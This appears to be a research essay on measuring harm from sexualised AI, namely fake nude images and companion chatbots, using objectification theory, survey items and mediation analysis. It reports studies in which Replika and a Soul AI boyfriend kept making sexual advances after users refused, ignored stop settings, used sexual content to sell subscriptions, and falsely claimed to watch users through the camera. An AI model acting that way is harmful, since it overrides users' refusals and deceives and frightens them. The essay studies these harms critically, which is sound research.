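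The questionnaire also has to specify who is doing the dehumanising. Chevallereau and colleagues asked what Antoine thinks of women, and they suspect that most participants took him to represent men in general. With AI there are several candidates. Qiu, Cheng and Yi (2026), in *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees*, surveyed 223 employees of Chinese financial firms, aged 45 or over. Those who felt more strongly that algorithms were evaluating their work were more likely to report, a month later, that their organisation treated them as an instrument. The questions about being treated as an instrument mentioned only the organisation, so the result can't show whether employees blamed the people behind the algorithm rather than the algorithm itself.

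A study of sexualised AI should therefore ask about each party separately. The answers below are invented, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely):

| Who treats you as less than fully human? | A woman whom a stranger undressed with a chatbot | A user whose chatbot makes unwanted remarks about her body |
|---|---|---|
| The person who requested it | 7 | Nobody requested it |
| The company that runs the system | 5 | 5 |
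| People who have seen the result | 6 | Nobody else has seen it |
| The AI system itself | 1 | 4 |

The two women's averages are almost the same, at 4.75 and 4.5, but the first woman mainly blames people who may know her, while the second can blame only a company and its product. The wording is "treats you" rather than "sees you" because someone who thinks a chatbot has no mind cannot believe that it "sees" her as anything, but she may still find it degrading when a machine assesses her body.

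### Whether anyone can objectify a persona

Objectifying a woman means treating her as a thing when she is not one, so the coding questions about objectification are awkward to apply to a persona. A company does own its chatbot character, and a user can replace her with another, so ownership and fungibility are facts about the software. A bank's customer service chatbot is also owned and replaceable, and it exists only to serve other people's purposes. If coders counted these features, they would have to classify nearly every chatbot as objectified.

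One solution is to compare a sexualised persona with a non-sexual one from a similar product and count only the features that differ. Both characters might belong to a company and do whatever the user wants, but only one keeps bringing up her breasts and accepts degradation as normal. Those differences come from how the designers chose to present her.

Other features, such as denial of autonomy and denial of subjectivity, assume that the object has autonomy or subjectivity to deny. Whether any AI system has experiences is disputed, and objectification theory cannot settle the question because it begins with a person who lives in a body and learns to monitor it. Giving a chatbot the body surveillance questionnaire would not help, because the chatbot would produce plausible answers based on text in which people describe such feelings.

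*Feeling Like a Woman*, a recent account of the theory, mentions that medical students objectify the cadavers they dissect so that they can work without being overcome by emotion. A cadaver cannot feel shame, but many people would still object if the students mocked it, because it was somebody's body. A persona has no such connection to a person unless its designers based it on a real woman. In that case, she is a depicted person, and researchers should ask her how she feels about the persona.

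People can also object to a persona because of what she suggests about women. A pornographic novel may present women as property, even though writing a cruel scene wrongs none of its characters. Showing that someone has wronged the persona requires evidence that she has interests of her own, while showing that she harms people requires evidence about her users or those who resemble her. Neither claim supports the other. A man might abuse a chatbot every night without treating women any differently, while one who is always polite to his might come to expect that women never refuse. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes a related hypothesis, that people who meet AI with humanlike emotions may come to see other humans differently.

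Metadehumanisation can capture part of the effect on women who resemble a persona. Suppose an app advertises obedient Asian girlfriends. An Asian woman who sees the advertisement may feel that the company and its customers regard women like her as less than human, even though no one has made an image of her or spoken to her. Researchers have often defined metadehumanisation as a perception about one's group, so they could use the existing questions with little change.

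An experiment on robots suggests a way to study how users see the persona. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), 201 people saw a picture of a woman and read that she was either a human or a perfectly humanlike robot. They then rated whether she had consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. A low rating for the robot may be correct, so it is not in itself objectification. Researchers could add a sexualised version of the picture and check whether the ratings drop further. If ratings of consciousness fell from 6 to 5 for the human and from 3 to 2 for the robot, sexualisation would have reduced the mind that people attribute to each by the same amount.

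### Adapting the theory

The experiments on imagined observers make it plausible that a machine can start the process that Fredrickson and Roberts described. They do not show that a machine's remarks affect people as strongly as a man's stare does, and the research on embarrassment gives some reason to expect a weaker effect.

Machines can produce so much material that researchers need to be careful about how they measure repetition. Liu and colleagues explain that a lasting tendency to self-objectify reflects how often passing reactions recur in a person's life and how central they are to it. Researchers should therefore count how many times someone feels observed, not how many outputs the machine produces. One fake image that a woman thinks about every day for a year would count 365 times, and a hundred that she never hears about would not count at all. The number of sources may also matter.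 If a hundred strangers comment on her body, she learns something about the society she lives in, but if one chatbot makes a hundred comments, she may only learn about an app that she can delete.

Text-only exchanges raise the question of whose body is involved. Antoine's questions show that a woman can feel dehumanised without anyone looking at her, but Chevallereau and colleagues did not measure whether she then watched her own body more. A user could well watch her body more if a chatbot asks about her figure. The theory gives much less reason to expect this if the conversation is only about the persona's imaginary body.

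| Part of the theory | Keep, change or drop | What to do when AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Keep the imagined observer, but do not assume that it is a man or even a person | Ask whom the target has in mind: the AI system, or the people who prompt, build or view |
| Intention | Drop it as a condition for psychological harm | Record separately what the people involved wanted, in order to judge their responsibility |
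| Repetition | Keep it, but change what is counted | Count the occasions on which the target feels observed, and the number of sources |
| Visibility | Change it from being seen to believing that one's body, or an image of it, can be seen | Ask who she thinks has seen it; use other measures for damage by viewers she does not know about |
| The body as target in text-only exchanges | Keep it if the exchange concerns the user's own body; otherwise drop it | Measure body surveillance in the first case and metadehumanisation in both |

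## Measuring harm from sexualised chatbots and companions

Sexualised chatbots could cause harm in two ways. A persona might make unwanted sexual remarks that leave a user feeling like a body rather than a person. A user might also get used to treating a persona as a sexual object and start treating women the same way. Objectification theory could explain the harm to the user if the remarks make her watch her own body, but it does not cover changes in how users see women. The same conversation can delight one user and distress another, so researchers need to know what each user wanted as well as what the chatbot wrote.

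### Complaints about Replika

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied complaints about Replika, a companion chatbot with more than 10 million registered users. They collected 154,315 English reviews posted on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023, and narrowed them down in four steps:

- They removed 51,730 reviews that were very short or longer than 68 tokens (words or parts of words).
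- A program that detects negative sentiment left 35,105 of the rest.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment.
- Human coders read the flagged reviews and rejected 240 as false alarms, which left 800.

This procedure probably missed many relevant reviews. The researchers excluded long reviews to save money, but the most upset users may have written the longest ones. The sentiment filter would drop a review from a user who liked the app but mentioned an unwanted advance in passing. The language model agreed well with two human coders on a test sample of 500 reviews (a kappa of .80), but nobody checked most of the roughly 34,000 reviews it did not flag.

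The researchers then sorted the 800 complaints by what had happened. One review could count under several headings.

| What users reported | Reviews | Share of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual messages used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, downvotes or stop commands that did not work | 85 | 10.6% |
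| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

The other percentages are probably too low because so many reviews lacked detail. About 37 per cent of the 483 more detailed complaints described sexual behaviour that continued after the user objected. One user had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but the chatbot flirted anyway.

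Many reviewers were disgusted or angry, and a few reported panic attacks or sleepless nights. Twenty-one said they were minors. Some users feared that the chatbot was watching them, because it had claimed to see them through the phone's camera. The claim was probably a hallucination, but imagining an observer can be enough to make someone self-objectify. The study can't show whether this happened, since none of its codes records how users felt about their own bodies. The reviews it quotes express fear and disgust more than shame about appearance.

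The complaints show that Replika made unwanted advances and that its safeguards failed some users. They do not show how often this happened. The 800 complaints are about 0.5 per cent of the reviews collected, but most people never review an app. The 800 would represent 8,000 affected users if one in ten wrote a complaint, and 800,000 if one in a thousand did.

Changes over time are more informative. Replika's avatars began sending selfies around September 2022. According to the paper's timeline, the share of reviews complaining of harassment peaked at 2.97 per cent that December, when male avatars also began sending erotic selfies. The press began covering the story just after the peak, so news coverage is unlikely to have caused it. Complaints fell sharply after an Italian regulator intervened and the developers restricted sexual features. This pattern suggests that design decisions affected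 how often users felt harassed. But users who missed the erotic features may have posted angry reviews, which would lower the share of harassment complaints even if their number stayed the same.

Reviews are weak evidence about mental health. They describe how someone felt while writing, and these didn't include the reviewer's age, gender or history. One reviewer who called the app traumatising had downloaded it because of existing anxiety, and nobody measured whether the chatbot made that anxiety worse.

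*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 heavy users of Replika and 15 of ChatGPT. Three of the Replika users had had disturbing experiences during role-play. One of them, a 40-year-old woman, had nightmares for several days after the chatbot unexpectedly described sexualised violence and she could not change the subject. She blamed the programming, not her companion. She also credited Replika with helping her to leave the house after years of withdrawal, so a questionnaire about her general well-being might have shown an improvement and missed the nightmares.

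The figure of three out of 15 also can't be used to estimate prevalence. Everyone in the study had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, which excluded people whom harassment had driven away in the first days. App reviews have the opposite bias, because users who are about to delete an app have a reason to complain.

### Inspecting the apps

Researchers can also record sexual content in an app without relying on users' reports. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps in November 2025. One researcher followed a script for each app, creating an account and a character, exploring the free features, and then paying for a subscription. Two researchers independently annotated recordings of the free and paid features and compared their notes. Three of their questions concerned stereotypes and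 sexual content:

- Does this part of the app make stereotyped assumptions about the user, and can the user correct them?
- Does the character reinforce stereotypes, and can the user change that?
- Is there erotic or objectifying content?

They recorded 55 instances and disagreed about only three.

| App | Stereotypes about the user | Stereotyped characters | Erotic or objectifying content | Total |
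|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linky | 3 | 6 | 24 | 33 |
| Paradot | 1 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HiWaifu | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Replika | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Linky showed women with exaggerated breasts and sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Turning off the notifications required changing at least four settings on two screens. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others, which a coder looking only for nudity would have missed.

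Dividing each app's total number of instances by the number of screens or messages inspected would make the comparison fairer. Linky has a large marketplace of characters, so anyone who explores it will see more pictures than in an app with a single companion. The question about "erotic or objectifying" content should also be two questions, one about erotic content and one about objectifying content. The researchers registered as a man who wanted to talk to women, so the results may not describe what a woman would see.

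Replika scored zero for erotic or objectifying content, which is surprising after so many complaints. The company may have restricted the chatbot since 2023, or the scripted visit may have involved too few messages to trigger such content. Recent reviews support the first explanation. For each app, Rauh and colleagues looked at the 20 reviews that most closely matched a description of stereotyped or erotic content. They found nine relevant complaints about Linky and only one about Replika.

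Another of the team's disagreements is especially relevant to harm. A character began teasing the user sensually while the user was talking about something else, and the annotators could not agree whether this was acceptable if the user had configured the character to be "flirty".

### Chosen and imposed sexual content

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. The study itself covers 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Many members had started the relationship by accident while using a chatbot for something else. Many reported benefits such as less loneliness, and few reported harm. But these are popular posts from a supportive, moderated community, so they are probably about as one-sided as complaints in an app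 store.

In *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, a study of Chinese women with AI companions, some participants said that talking about sex with the AI had helped them accept their own desires. Users can also enjoy such conversations without being deceived. In the *Flirting With or Through Media* experiment, a sexual chatbot aroused participants whether it gave human-like or machine-like cues, and most of those who saw the human-like version knew it was a bot. Research on sexual technology has often overlooked women as users. The review *Human–Robot Interaction and Sexbots* found almost no studies of women using male sex robots.

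Rauh and colleagues mention that some Replika users were distressed when the app's restrictions took away erotic role-play. An evaluator who counted all sexual content as harmful would wrongly conclude that the restrictions had only benefits.

People who choose a romantic chatbot may still object to some of what it does. For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 users, 15 of them women, of an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul. They liked its constant availability, but several were uncomfortable with how quickly it became intimate. It called one woman "baby" from the beginning. Another said that when she asked it to slow down, it answered that it was her husband and asked why it couldn't express intimacy. The app displays an intimacy bar and sells a button that makes it fill faster, so the company may have a commercial reason to rush intimacy. A Replika user who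 had paid for the "Romantic Partner" setting complained that the chatbot role-played an assault.

The setting a user has chosen is therefore a poor measure of consent. Researchers should look at each sexual exchange and establish who started it, whether the user wanted it, and what happened if the user refused. Participants could donate their chat logs and mark the messages they had wanted, while coders who had not seen those marks identified refusals. Two measures would then be useful:

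imposed share = unwanted sexual messages from the chatbot / all sexual messages from the chatbot

persistence = refusals the chatbot ignored / all refusals

The figures below are for two invented users.

| | Maria, who chose a romantic partner | Lena, who chose a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual messages received | 200 | 12 |
| Unwanted sexual messages | 10 | 12 |
| Imposed share | 5% | 100% |
| Refusals | 5 | 5 |
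| Refusals ignored | 1 | 4 |
| Persistence | 20% | 80% |

A study that counted all sexual messages would record almost 17 times as much exposure for Maria as for Lena. Counting only unwanted messages would make the two women look similar, but persistence shows that Lena had far less control. Researchers should collect the ratings soon after each conversation, because Maria might change her mind about what she had wanted if the relationship ended badly. Coders can also use the logs to check the ratings. If a user refused three times, gave in, and later marked the exchange as wanted, the logs would still show the refusals.

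Sexualised content may be harmful even when the user wants it. A user may enjoy hearing her companion praise her figure but then check her appearance more often. In objectification theory, welcome attention can also lead to self-objectification. Someone else may find an imposed message frightening without thinking about her own body. A study should therefore measure both self-objectification and distress, for wanted and unwanted content. If self-objectification rises equally after wanted and unwanted remarks, but only the unwanted ones cause distress, the distress must have another source, such as the loss of control.

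### Carry-over from personas to women

Some users worry that men who treat female personas as objects will treat women the same way. Three Replika users in Manoli and colleagues' study, two women and a non-binary person, had noticed men in online communities talking about their female companions in exploitative ways. One said it gave "a generation of men more access to treating women this way". A male ChatGPT user said he was polite to the chatbot because he thought mistreating it would eventually lead him to mistreat people. These are predictions, and the study did not measure how any of the users treated women.

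Comparing men who use such personas with men who do not would be misleading, because any greater sexism among users might have existed before they downloaded the app. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey in which people with more hostile sexism (openly negative attitudes towards women) were more interested in a sexual relationship with a robot.

The evidence that carry-over could happen is indirect. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) cites research suggesting that sexist content in video games influences players' attitudes. It also describes an experiment by Ford and colleagues in which men already high in hostile sexism were more likely to defend the existing position of women and men after hearing sexist humour than after neutral humour. In an experiment in *The role of objectification in young men's perpetration of intimate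 partner violence*, men led to focus on their girlfriends' appearance then behaved more aggressively towards them in a laboratory task. But these men were thinking about a real woman from the start, so the experiment does not test whether the effect can begin with a persona.

Chatbots can change what people think. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment with 53 people in which one chatbot tried to make their moral judgements stricter or more lenient, while another discussed neutral subjects. But the first chatbot had instructions to persuade. A persona that merely tolerates abuse makes no argument about women, so its influence could be much weaker.

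Other findings count against the idea that behaviour towards chatbots carries over to people. Lima and Morisseau describe a study by De Angeli and Brahnam of people's conversations with Jabberwacky, an early chatbot. Users insulted it and made sexual comments far more often than people do with each other, and the researchers concluded that users knew their words were harmless. This difference may well mean that people keep the two kinds of conversation separate. In a later study, Strait and colleagues found that people who were abusive towards robots were also more abusive in their tweets, but they attributed this to antisocial personalities rather than to a habit learned from robots. Researchers have also largely revised earlier claims that video games make players violent. Even the experiment with girlfriends found mostly no effect on how the men saw them. Focusing on appearance lowered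 one measure of the women's humanness but did not reduce the other measures of personhood.

The older chatbot research may understate the risk today. Lima and Morisseau point out that people now talk to each other through interfaces that look much like a chatbot's, which could make it harder to keep their habits with chatbots separate from their habits with people.

There is more direct evidence that attitudes carry over from one AI system to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people's view of their own companion strongly predicted how they saw an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. Manoli and colleagues' survey of 202 users found that people who wanted more rights for their own chatbot also wanted more rights for AI in general. Neither result shows that behaviour towards AI carries over to humans.

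Users differ on how AI companions affect their human relationships. Some people interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) compared their real partners with an idealised AI, while one said their relationship had improved because the AI relieved stress. One of Lai and Cheon's participants said she might rather not date at all if she couldn't find someone like her AI boyfriend. Expecting more of a partner differs from objectifying them, so a study should measure the two separately.

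Lima and Morisseau conclude there is little evidence that people who abuse AI assistants go on to treat other people the same way. That is a fair reading, but most of the studies above did not measure attitudes to women after weeks with a sexual persona, so they can't rule the effect out. An evaluator should treat this carry-over as a hypothesis and leave it out of any estimate of harm.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, which shows that a similar experiment on sexualised companions is feasible. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that two of the strongest studies on whether companions weaken social skills or replace human contact lacked a comparison group that did not use AI. To test whether using a sexualised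 companion affects hostile sexism, researchers could compare it with both a non-sexual companion and an activity without AI, measuring hostile sexism before and after.

Researchers should also ask participants whether they share their chats. Lima and Morisseau argue that abusing a female-voiced assistant in private is unlikely to reinforce a social norm, but doing so in front of others may signal that such talk about women is normal. If they are right, the online communities that Replika users worried about could do more harm than the private conversations.

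### Proposed questions for text and voice

Existing scales barely cover conversations with a machine. Nobody has validated the questions proposed below, so researchers should not yet use them to estimate harm. The questions about the AI's behaviour follow the three forms of harassment that Namvarpour and colleagues distinguish: sexist or demeaning content, unwanted sexual attention, and sexual coercion.

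| What it measures | Proposed statement | Text or voice |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning content | The AI made a demeaning remark about my gender or sexuality. | Both |
| Sexual attention | The AI turned a conversation sexual when I had not. | Both |
| Sexual attention | The AI commented on my body or asked about it. | Both |
| Sexual attention | The AI's tone of voice became sexual when I had not invited it. | Voice |
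| Sexual attention | The AI made a sexual comment about how my voice sounds. | Voice |
| Coercion | The AI continued with sexual content after I asked it to stop. | Both |
| Coercion | The app used sexual messages or pictures to get me to pay. | Both |
| Imagined observer | The AI gave me the impression that it could see me. | Both |
| Self-objectification | During the conversation, I thought about how my body would look to someone else. | Both |
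| Self-objectification | I paid more attention to how my voice sounded than to what I wanted to say. | Voice |
| Metadehumanisation | The company behind this AI treats people like me as less than fully human. | Both |
| Treatment of the persona | I continued a sexual scene after the character objected. | Both |
| Treatment of the persona | I showed other people a conversation in which I degraded the character. | Both |

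Participants would rate how often the AI had behaved in the ways described, and how often they had done so in the ways asked about them, in the past month, from "never" to "every day". They would answer the self-objectification questions straight after a conversation, and rate their agreement with the statement about the company.

Voice needs its own questions because it may make a persona more convincing. Some of Lai and Cheon's participants said that the AI boyfriend's pauses, laughter and breathing made them feel they were with someone. Others can also judge a user's voice as part of the body, so people might monitor their voices as they do their looks. This is speculative, and someone may listen to her own voice only because the app keeps getting her words wrong.

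Each statement about the AI's behaviour needs three follow-up questions, based on the standard of consent that Namvarpour and colleagues recommend: "Did you want this?", "Did you know beforehand that the AI might do it?" and "Could you stop it easily?" A user who answers yes to all three has described content they chose. If a user wanted the conversation but could not stop it, they have described something they chose at first that was later imposed on them.

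Researchers should not add the answers into a single score. They also should not expect high internal consistency from the questions about the AI's behaviour, because an app that sells erotic pictures need not comment on anyone's voice. The two self-objectification questions for voice conversations should correlate if both measure the same habit of self-watching.

To validate the questions, researchers would first need to interview users about the wording, because some may take "the AI" to mean their companion's personality and others the whole app. They could then check the answers against donated chat logs, partly to see whether people under-report their own degrading behaviour. Questions about attitudes to women should go in a separate questionnaire that does not mention chatbots, so that participants are less likely to guess the purpose and adjust their answers.

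## Designing a study and calculating how much harm the theory explains

To find out how much of the harm objectification theory explains, researchers have to measure exposure, self-objectification and symptoms in the same people, because a questionnaire about distress alone can't show how the distress arose. They can then estimate how much of the link between exposure and symptoms occurs through self-objectification. The closest existing test is a Canadian survey about online sexual harassment.

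### A Canadian survey of online harassment

For *Technology-Facilitated Sexual Harassment Against Women and Psychological Dysfunction*, Casey Oliver and colleagues recruited 629 women between October 2020 and March 2021, before AI image generators were in common use. They excluded 147 for careless answers and one for an incomplete questionnaire, which left 481. Two thirds were full-time students.

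The women reported how often in their lives they had received unwanted sexual material, requests, comments, jokes or rumours through technology. Where possible, separate questions covered material about the sender, the woman herself and other people. A study of fake images would need the same distinction. The women also completed the body surveillance questions and questionnaires about eating problems, alcohol and sexual desire.

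Oliver and colleagues treated surveillance as the mediator between harassment and each outcome. For eating problems, where 385 women had complete answers, their results amount to two equations:

surveillance = constant + 0.08 × harassment

eating symptoms = constant + 0.23 × harassment + 0.76 × surveillance

Multiplying the link from harassment to surveillance by the link from surveillance to eating symptoms gives the indirect effect, the part of the association that runs through surveillance:

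indirect effect = 0.08 × 0.76 ≈ 0.06

total = 0.06 + 0.23 = 0.29

mediated share = 0.06 / 0.29 ≈ 21 per cent

About a fifth of the association therefore passes through self-objectification, as measured by surveillance. The remaining 0.23 is called the direct effect, which only means that surveillance does not account for it.

The researchers used bootstrapping to estimate how precise the indirect effect was. A computer drew thousands of new samples from the participants, with some women appearing several times and others not at all, and recalculated the effect for each sample. The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from 0.03 to 0.10. Even if the total effect of 0.29 were exactly right, the mediated share could be anywhere from about 10 to 34 per cent.

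### From points to standard deviations

These numbers are hard to interpret because each questionnaire has its own scale. Miočević, O’Rourke and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, recommend converting the indirect effect into standard deviations:

standardised indirect effect = indirect effect × standard deviation of exposure / standard deviation of outcome

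The standard deviations in the Canadian survey were 21.25 for harassment, 8.37 for surveillance and 20.17 for eating symptoms. The same kind of conversion works for each link:

| Link | In points | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment to surveillance | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Surveillance to eating symptoms | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Indirect effect | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Direct effect | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.29 | 0.31 |

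The total is close to the simple correlation of .30 between harassment and eating symptoms. If one woman has experienced a standard deviation more harassment than another, we would expect her to score about 6 points higher on an eating questionnaire that runs from 0 to 130. Only 1.3 of those points would come through surveillance. The researchers gave points for mild answers that normally score zero, so the usual screening threshold does not apply, and it is unclear how many more women this would put at risk of an eating disorder.

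The paper's effect size of 0.003 looks negligible because it is for a one-point difference in harassment, while women typically differed by about 21 points. Miočević and colleagues consider this per-point version ideal when the exposure has only two values, such as having or not having found a fake image of oneself.

### Alcohol and sexual desire

The indirect effect on alcohol problems was statistically significant but only about 0.03 standard deviations, half the effect on eating symptoms. Fredrickson and Roberts did not include alcohol problems among the outcomes they predicted in 1997. Other researchers added them later, reasoning that women may drink to cope with shame and low mood. Drinking could also come first, since it may make women more vulnerable to sexual violence.

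The prediction about sexual function failed. Surveillance did not significantly predict sexual desire, and women who had experienced more harassment reported more desire rather than less (a correlation of .24). This may be because women who are more interested in sex use dating apps more and encounter more harassment there.

This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the theory mainly concerns arousal and orgasm. The researchers asked about both but left the answers out. Many of these questions let women answer that they had not had sex in the past four weeks, and the researchers could not tell whether women who gave that answer had a sexual problem or no partner. A study of AI images should ask these women why they had not had sex.

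### When the mediator and the outcome overlap

Oliver and colleagues planned to measure self-objectification with the surveillance and body shame questions together, but dropped the shame questions after noticing how much they resembled the eating questionnaire. Body shame correlated with eating symptoms at .62, compared with .40 for surveillance. A woman who says she would be ashamed for people to know her weight, and then that she is terrified of being overweight, has reported much the same worry twice.

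Milson, Ashton-Rowling and colleagues (2025), in *Online Sexual Harassment, Disordered Eating Attitudes, and Body Shame in Young Women*, asked nearly the same question but used body shame as the mediator. They surveyed 146 young women in Britain, and their mediated share was twice as large:

| | Oliver and colleagues: surveillance | Milson and colleagues: body shame |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment to mediator | 0.20 | 0.23 |
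| Mediator to eating symptoms | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Indirect effect | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Mediated share | 21% | 41% |

Almost all of the difference comes from the link between the mediator and eating symptoms, which are measured with overlapping questions. If that link had been 0.32 in the British study too, the mediated share would have been about 23 per cent. Some of the stronger link may be real, because shame comes closer to eating disorders in the theory's chain, but nobody can tell from these studies how much.

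An evaluator could easily double the apparent importance of objectification by choosing shame as the mediator. To avoid this, they can remove the questions that overlap between the shame and outcome measures and recalculate, or choose an outcome that overlaps less with shame, such as post-traumatic stress.

Random errors in the answers, by contrast, make the indirect effect look too small. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, calculate that the underestimate is about 20 per cent when the mediator has a reliability of .80. The surveillance questions in the Canadian survey had an internal consistency of .84. If that is a fair estimate of their reliability, the mediated share would have been about 25 per cent without random error.

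### What happens when researchers ask again

More seriously, Oliver and colleagues measured everything at once, so they cannot use their equations to confirm the order of events. They also mention that time spent online could increase both harassment and self-objectification.

In *Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Relationships Between Young Student Women's Experiences*, Dollimore, Hurst and colleagues (2024) tested the theory's predicted order of effects by surveying British students twice, ten weeks apart. Within each survey, surveillance statistically accounted for part of the link between harassment on social media and body shame. But among the 207 women whose answers the researchers could match, harassment in the first survey had no significant indirect effect on shame in the second. Women with more body shame at the start had slightly higher surveillance ten weeks later, the reverse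 of what the theory predicts. This last finding is tentative because the researchers added that path to their model only after the planned version fitted poorly.

The two surveys also show that a mediated share can be unstable. The share calculated from the published coefficients was about 39 per cent in the first survey and 56 per cent in the second, although the women in the second had also answered the first. According to Miočević and colleagues, researchers need about 500 participants for a stable estimate.

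Ten weeks may be too short for self-objectification to change. In *Longitudinal relationship between experience of sexual harassment and 2-year body image*, Hayes, Lonergan and colleagues (2022) followed 1,034 Australian adolescents for two years, surveying them each year. They report that harassed girls self-objectified more after one year, and that girls who self-objectified more were more worried about their weight and shape a year after that. This is the order the theory predicts, but the indirect effect narrowly missed statistical significance. For boys, harassment did not predict later self-objectification.

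The results for girls also depend on whether a higher score means more or less self-objectification. Harassed girls scored about two points lower on the ranking questionnaire. The paper says that higher scores mean more self-objectification, yet Hayes and colleagues interpret the lower scores as an increase in it. They are probably right, because the paper also describes subtracting appearance scores from competence scores, which would reverse the scale. But then its statement that boys self-objectified more than girls is backwards.

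The Australian study is also an example of when not to calculate a mediated share. Among girls, harassment was linked to 0.08 more points of concern about weight and shape on a scale from 0 to 6. Of this, 0.05 ran through self-objectification, 0.02 through general distress, and 0.01 was direct. The share mediated by self-objectification would be about 60 per cent, but the researchers could not distinguish the total from zero. An evaluator should always report the total and the standardised indirect effect next to the share.

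### Three groups of women

A better study of fabricated images would compare women who know someone has made a fake sexual image of them, women whose real intimate images someone has shared without consent, and women with neither experience. Comparing the women with fake images to those with neither experience would show how much harm the abuse does. Comparing them to the women whose real images were shared would show which effects are specific to fabrication, such as having to prove the image is false.

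The groups must be similar in other respects. *Investigating the psychological impact of cyber sexual harassment* (Iroegbu et al., 2024) found that women were more likely to have experienced online harassment if they were younger, had more social media followers or had also experienced harassment in person. All of these could also affect body surveillance, so researchers should record and adjust for them.

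Ideally, researchers start measuring before the abuse. If a woman joins a study a month after finding a fake image, her first answers include the initial shock. Adjusting for those answers, as researchers usually do in longitudinal studies, would remove this harm from the estimate. Nobody can predict who will become a victim, but researchers who already survey thousands of people every year could add a few questions about fake images and body surveillance now. When some participants later discover fake images of themselves, researchers could compare their answers from before and after.

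After the discovery, researchers could survey the women at one, three, six and twelve months, and question them several times a day for one week in between. The frequent questions would detect effects that come and go within hours. The main analysis might then use two equations:

surveillance at 3 months = *a* × fake image + surveillance before the image + background

depression at 6 months = *b* × surveillance at 3 months + *c* × fake image + depression before the image + background

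The indirect effect is *a* × *b*. The background variables include age, number of followers and earlier harassment. For each woman without a sexualised AI image, the researchers would use the same dates as for a similar woman who has one.

Researchers should repeat the depression analysis for trauma, daily functioning and reputation. *Psychological Violence in Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, a review by Mento, Praticò and colleagues (2025), describes studies in which victims also reported post-traumatic symptoms, suicidal thoughts, loss of trust and social withdrawal. Researchers should also test other mediators, including metadehumanisation and fear that the image will resurface. Hayes and colleagues did something similar when they analysed self-objectification and general distress together.

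Threats would complicate even this design. Suppose a man posts a fake image of a woman and strangers then threaten her. The threats could make her both watch her appearance more and become depressed, so surveillance and depression would rise together even if neither caused the other. Schuler and colleagues warn that simply adding such a variable to the equation biases the estimate of the direct effect, because the threats result from the image.

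One solution is to ask how much less depressed depicted women would be if a programme reduced their surveillance to the level of other women. Researchers can estimate this even when an image leads to threats, provided they have measured the threats and everything else that affects both surveillance and depression. They should also calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn the result. Schuler and colleagues report that fewer than 5 per cent of published mediation studies include any such check.

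### Predictions to register in advance

With so many possible combinations of mediators, outcomes and dates, researchers should register their main predictions before seeing the data. For fabricated images, these might be:

- Women with fake images will show more surveillance at three months than women with neither experience.
- Higher surveillance at three months will predict more depression at six months.
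- Surveillance will explain less than half of the total effect on trauma symptoms.

The registration should also state which result would count against the theory, such as a rise in depression without a rise in surveillance. Dollimore and colleagues registered their analysis before the second survey and reported that none of their predictions about change over time had come true. Without the registration, they could have published the two one-time analyses as support for the theory.

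The direction of every score belongs in the registration too, given the confusion in the Australian study.

### How many participants

Oliver and colleagues aimed for 558 women, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an indirect effect when both links are small, usually about 0.14 standard deviations each. The indirect effect is then only 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations. Their eating analysis included only 385 women but still detected an effect because both links were stronger than 0.14.

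For a comparison of two equal groups, 558 women means 279 in each. Three groups would need 837 women who finish the study. If researchers lose 23 per cent to careless answers, as in the Canadian survey, and a third of the rest drop out, as in the British one, they need to start with about 550 women in each group:

279 / (0.77 × 0.66) ≈ 550

At the RMIT-led survey's rate of 3.8 per cent for women, researchers would have to screen about 14,500 women to find 550 who know they have been targeted by AI-generated image-based abuse. That is too many for most university departments, but researchers could split the screening across several national surveys that use the same questions.

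Surveying the same women repeatedly can reduce the number of participants needed. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size determination for mediation analysis of longitudinal data*, simulated studies with two to five measurements per person and published software for the calculation. They found that researchers need more participants when each person's answers change little over time, which is usually true of women's surveillance scores. The simulations also relate exposure, mediator and outcome on the same occasion, so researchers who expect a delay of months would have to run their own simulations.

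A team that can find only 100 depicted women should still study them. It could estimate the total harm reasonably well, but it should not publish a mediated share.

### Ethical limits

Researchers cannot make fake sexual images of people without their consent to study the effects. Making them with consent would risk upsetting participants and still not show the effects of the abuse, because the lack of consent is central to it. Experiments should therefore use images of invented people and adult viewers who know beforehand that they will see sexualised pictures.

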